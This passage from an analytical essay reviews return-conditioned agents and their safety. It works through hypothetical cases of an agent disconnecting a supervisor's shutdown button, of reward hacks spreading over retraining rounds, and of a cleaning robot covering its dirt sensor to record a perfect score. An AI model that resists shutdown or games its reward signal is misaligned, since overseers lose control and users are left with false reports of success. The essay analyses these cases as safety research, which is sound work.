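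The split reading most accurately describes a plain return-conditioned agent. It is compatible with Srivastava and colleagues' standard, since a user can judge the agent by how well it follows commands while expecting the training data to influence how it carries them out.

### How repairs and retraining change the answer

Some changes to the method make it more plausible that the requested return is the system's objective. Doctor compares the requested return with the estimated value of each proposed action, so its choice depends on expected consequences, although the proposals still come from imitation. ESPER does less to support this view because its agent still copies the actions common under each label, even though the labels no longer give credit for luck.

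Other fixes remove the requested return, so it cannot be the system's objective. RECAP uses a fixed label instead, and Reinformer picks its own return in each state. If Reinformer has a stable objective, it lies in the rule that picks that return.

Repeatedly retraining an agent on its own successes, with success defined the same way each time, gradually removes the influence of the original data, and in the exact theory the agent's policy becomes optimal. Saying that the agent aims for success then describes its behaviour well, while calling the behaviour imitation explains almost nothing, because the agent is imitating itself.

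But the requested return then controls the agent less. In tic-tac-toe, retraining on games played to win improved the model even when it wasn't conditioned on winning. Online Decision Transformer came to behave much the same for most requested returns. The goal was now in the network's weights rather than the input, so a user couldn't change it by requesting a different return.

Korbak points out in a reply to Marks that this process needs the real environment. If a model generated its own episodes and rewards and then trained on them without selection, its updates would cancel out on average. The pressure towards a goal comes from actual rewards and from the program that uses them to select or label episodes.

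### The shutdown game

An agent that doesn't single-mindedly pursue its score might be easier to control. In *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, Raymond Douglas (2024) argues that agents built by conditioning a predictive model are not utility maximisers, which always take the action with the highest expected value on some scale. Douglas also argues that such agents would not resist certain kinds of shutdown. A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or switch it off.

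In Douglas's example, a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. In 1 per cent of games, a supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets its reward to zero. The player can disconnect the button while making any other move, so it loses nothing by disconnecting it. A score maximiser would do this immediately. But if the recorded players rarely disconnected the button, a model conditioned on a high score would rarely do so either.

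Suppose one recorded player in 1,000 disconnected the button at the start, and a tenth of uninterrupted games reach the requested score. The chance of reaching it is then 10 per cent with the button disconnected and 9.9 per cent otherwise. Conditioning on that score multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 10/9.9, so the probability rises from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent. The agent can still play well, because good moves affect the score far more than the button does. Douglas compares this to quantilisation, which chooses at random from the better part of a range of typical actions instead of taking the best one.

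The example is a convincing case of an agent that doesn't maximise its score. The formula with the Kullback–Leibler term still describes the agent's choices, so it can still be described as maximising something. The agent also has no preference for leaving the button alone. If 99 per cent of recorded players slapped a button with a 1 per cent chance of destroying them, as Douglas imagines in reply to a reader, the conditioned agent would slap it too.

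Douglas acknowledges that the result depends entirely on the training data and would probably fail if the supervisor needed two successive actions to shut the player down. A likely reason is that the player could observe the first action before the shutdown was complete. After that action, the only games that still reached a high score might be those in which the player disconnected the button. An agent conditioned on a high score would then disconnect the button almost every time, even if disconnection was rare overall.

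A commenter raised a similar problem in which the supervisor can press the button at any time step. If the supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it at each step, only about 0.004 per cent of games with a working button last 1,000 steps. Suppose every game that lasts 1,000 steps earns the requested score, and no shorter game does. Even if only one recorded player in 1,000 disconnected the button at the start, about 96 per cent of the games with that score would come from players who disconnected it, so the agent would disconnect it about 96 per cent of the time.

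The commenter was mainly concerned with scores higher than any in the data, where a model that generalised well might infer that it had to disconnect the button. Douglas replied that an action's rarity still counts against it, even if the model predicts that it would help. Both factors matter. If disconnecting has no other effect, and $q$ is the chance that a working button would end the game, conditioning on a high score multiplies the odds of disconnecting by

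$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

This is 1.01 in Douglas's game and about 23,000 in the 1,000-step version. The safety argument therefore covers rare shutdowns but offers little protection when shutdown is the main obstacle to the requested score.

Small probabilities can also add up over many steps. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of disconnecting the button at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. Douglas suggests lowering the temperature, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones rarer. This should help when disconnecting is unlikely, but it would make disconnecting even more likely when conditioning has already made it the likely action.

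Another commenter asked where the recorded games would come from. If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent produced them, that agent might already have learned to disconnect the button. If the players acted at random, the model would need repeated retraining to become good at the game, and each round would make disconnecting slightly more likely. In the numerical example, the probability of disconnecting would take about 690 exact rounds to rise from one in 1,000 to one half, but it would keep rising after that.

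*Using predictors in corrigible systems* avoids this problem by limiting its proposal to models that still act as predictors, without reinforcement learning or other training that would distort their probabilities. Douglas and colleagues go further and suggest, as a possible approach, designing the training data so that agents misjudge what they can control or which long plans they could complete. Their experiments give reason for caution, because further training on an agent's own actions removed most of its false certainty in the padlock task.

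### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Marks makes a broader case for agents that stay close to human demonstrations. People follow many rules that no reward function includes. If nobody in the data ever knocks over a vase, an agent trained to imitate that data is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't depend on vases. The same goes for deception, resisting shutdown and reward hacking (getting a high recorded reward in a way the designer didn't intend). Marks presents these arguments as tentative and worth testing experimentally.

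One commenter objected that once an agent strays close to a vase, it is in a situation the demonstrators avoided, so the data don't cover what to do next. Marks accepted this as a weakness. The argument for staying close to the data applies only while the agent remains in situations the data describe.

To exceed human performance, the agent has to learn from its own episodes, which may contain new behaviour. Marks compares three ways of setting the requested return. A fixed request resembles satisficing, which seeks a result that is good enough. A request for, say, the top 5 per cent of previous returns resembles quantilisation and rises as the agent improves. A third method favours higher returns exponentially. Marks prefers the percentile method and considers the exponential one the least safe, because it can make an unusual action likely if its reward is high enough.

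The same commenter imagined an agent that usually earns about 100 and then finds a hack worth 10,000. The commenter argued that one such discovery could completely change a model of the environment, and that the agent might adopt the hack at once. Marks replied with an example in which one of 10,000 stored episodes contains the hack. A request for the top 5 per cent matches 500 episodes, 499 of them normal. A network that switched to the hack would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make the hack only slightly more likely.

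Marks is right about the first update. How long the hack stays rare is another matter. Suppose the agent fits its data exactly, always requests the top 5 per cent, and replaces the entire store with 10,000 new episodes in each round. Suppose also that the hack works whenever the agent tries it:

| Rounds of new episodes | Episodes with the hack | Share of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
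| 1 | 20 | 4% |
| 2 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100% |

People would have one or two rounds to notice the hack while it was still uncommon. Marks suggests always keeping some share of human episodes in the data, for example half. In this calculation, that lowers the hack's share of the top 500 to 20 per cent after two rounds, but the share still reaches 100 per cent after the third because the hacked episodes outscore all the human ones. Marks also proposes human feedback that gives the hack a low reward, which would address the cause. If the user requested a return of 10,000 directly, only the single hacked episode would match, so a model that fit the data exactly would copy it immediately.

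The commenter suggested that even a moderate request could encourage a hack, because an agent that controlled its score could stop at exactly the requested number. Marks answered that this describes an agent that tries to make the requested return as likely as possible, whereas training teaches the agent to imitate past episodes that earned that return. The training loss supports Marks's account, since it is lowest when the agent chooses each action as often as it was chosen in those episodes.

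The commenter also argued that larger models increasingly plan to predict well. Marks replied that such a model should still plan to produce typical behaviour for the requested return. This is a reasonable answer for requests common in the data. But an unprecedented request has no typical behaviour to reproduce, and a network that has learned to plan might use that ability to achieve the requested return. Marks proposes experiments that could help, such as checking whether a retrained agent discovers a known Qbert bug that gives unlimited points, and how quickly the agent comes to rely on the bug.

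### When the recorded reward is wrong

The returns in the data are those the reward function or sensor recorded, so a request for a high return also selects episodes whose recorded return was too high. Steiner (2022), in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, makes this argument about language models conditioned on human ratings. The model learns to write text that would receive a requested rating, and raters have biases that some texts exploit. Steiner expects this exploitation to increase as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

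Suppose a cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor in 20 of 1,000 training episodes and records a perfect score of 100 in each. In the other 980, it cleans with the sensor uncovered, scoring 80 about half the time and 100 about 2 per cent of the time. A request for 80 matches only episodes with the sensor uncovered. A request for 100 matches the 20 episodes with it covered and about 20 with it uncovered. A user who requested 100 to get a cleaner room would therefore find that the conditioned robot covered the sensor about half the time, leaving the room dirty but recording a perfect score.

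A moderate request helps in this example because cheating always produces an extreme score. Steiner makes a similar point in comparing conditioning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards the highest rating available, even if getting it means exploiting the raters' biases. Conditioning on a rating that good answers regularly receive exploits those biases less. But Steiner warns that conditioning often performs worse, because predicting the full range of human responses is harder than finding one that scores well. Steiner thinks the danger comes from the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them.

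This problem is difficult to rule out by designing a better reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call an imperfect reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant. Any useful but imperfect reward can therefore rise while the true reward falls. The theorem doesn't predict how often this will happen, and an agent that stays close to good demonstrations may never reach the policies where it does.

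Russo's formula for return thresholds also applies when the sensor that records success is faulty. A single policy change that conditions on recorded success does harm if the actions that improve recorded success tend to worsen the true outcome.

Methods that correct for luck help with only some measurement errors. If a sensor occasionally adds 20 points at random, averaging over similar episodes removes most of the effect. But if covering the sensor reliably produces a score of 100, the average score for doing so is also 100. A method such as ESPER would label it a dependable way to earn that return, and Doctor would estimate its value at 100. Because these methods estimate the recorded reward more accurately, they can make an agent better at cheating whenever cheating is the most reliable way to earn the requested return.
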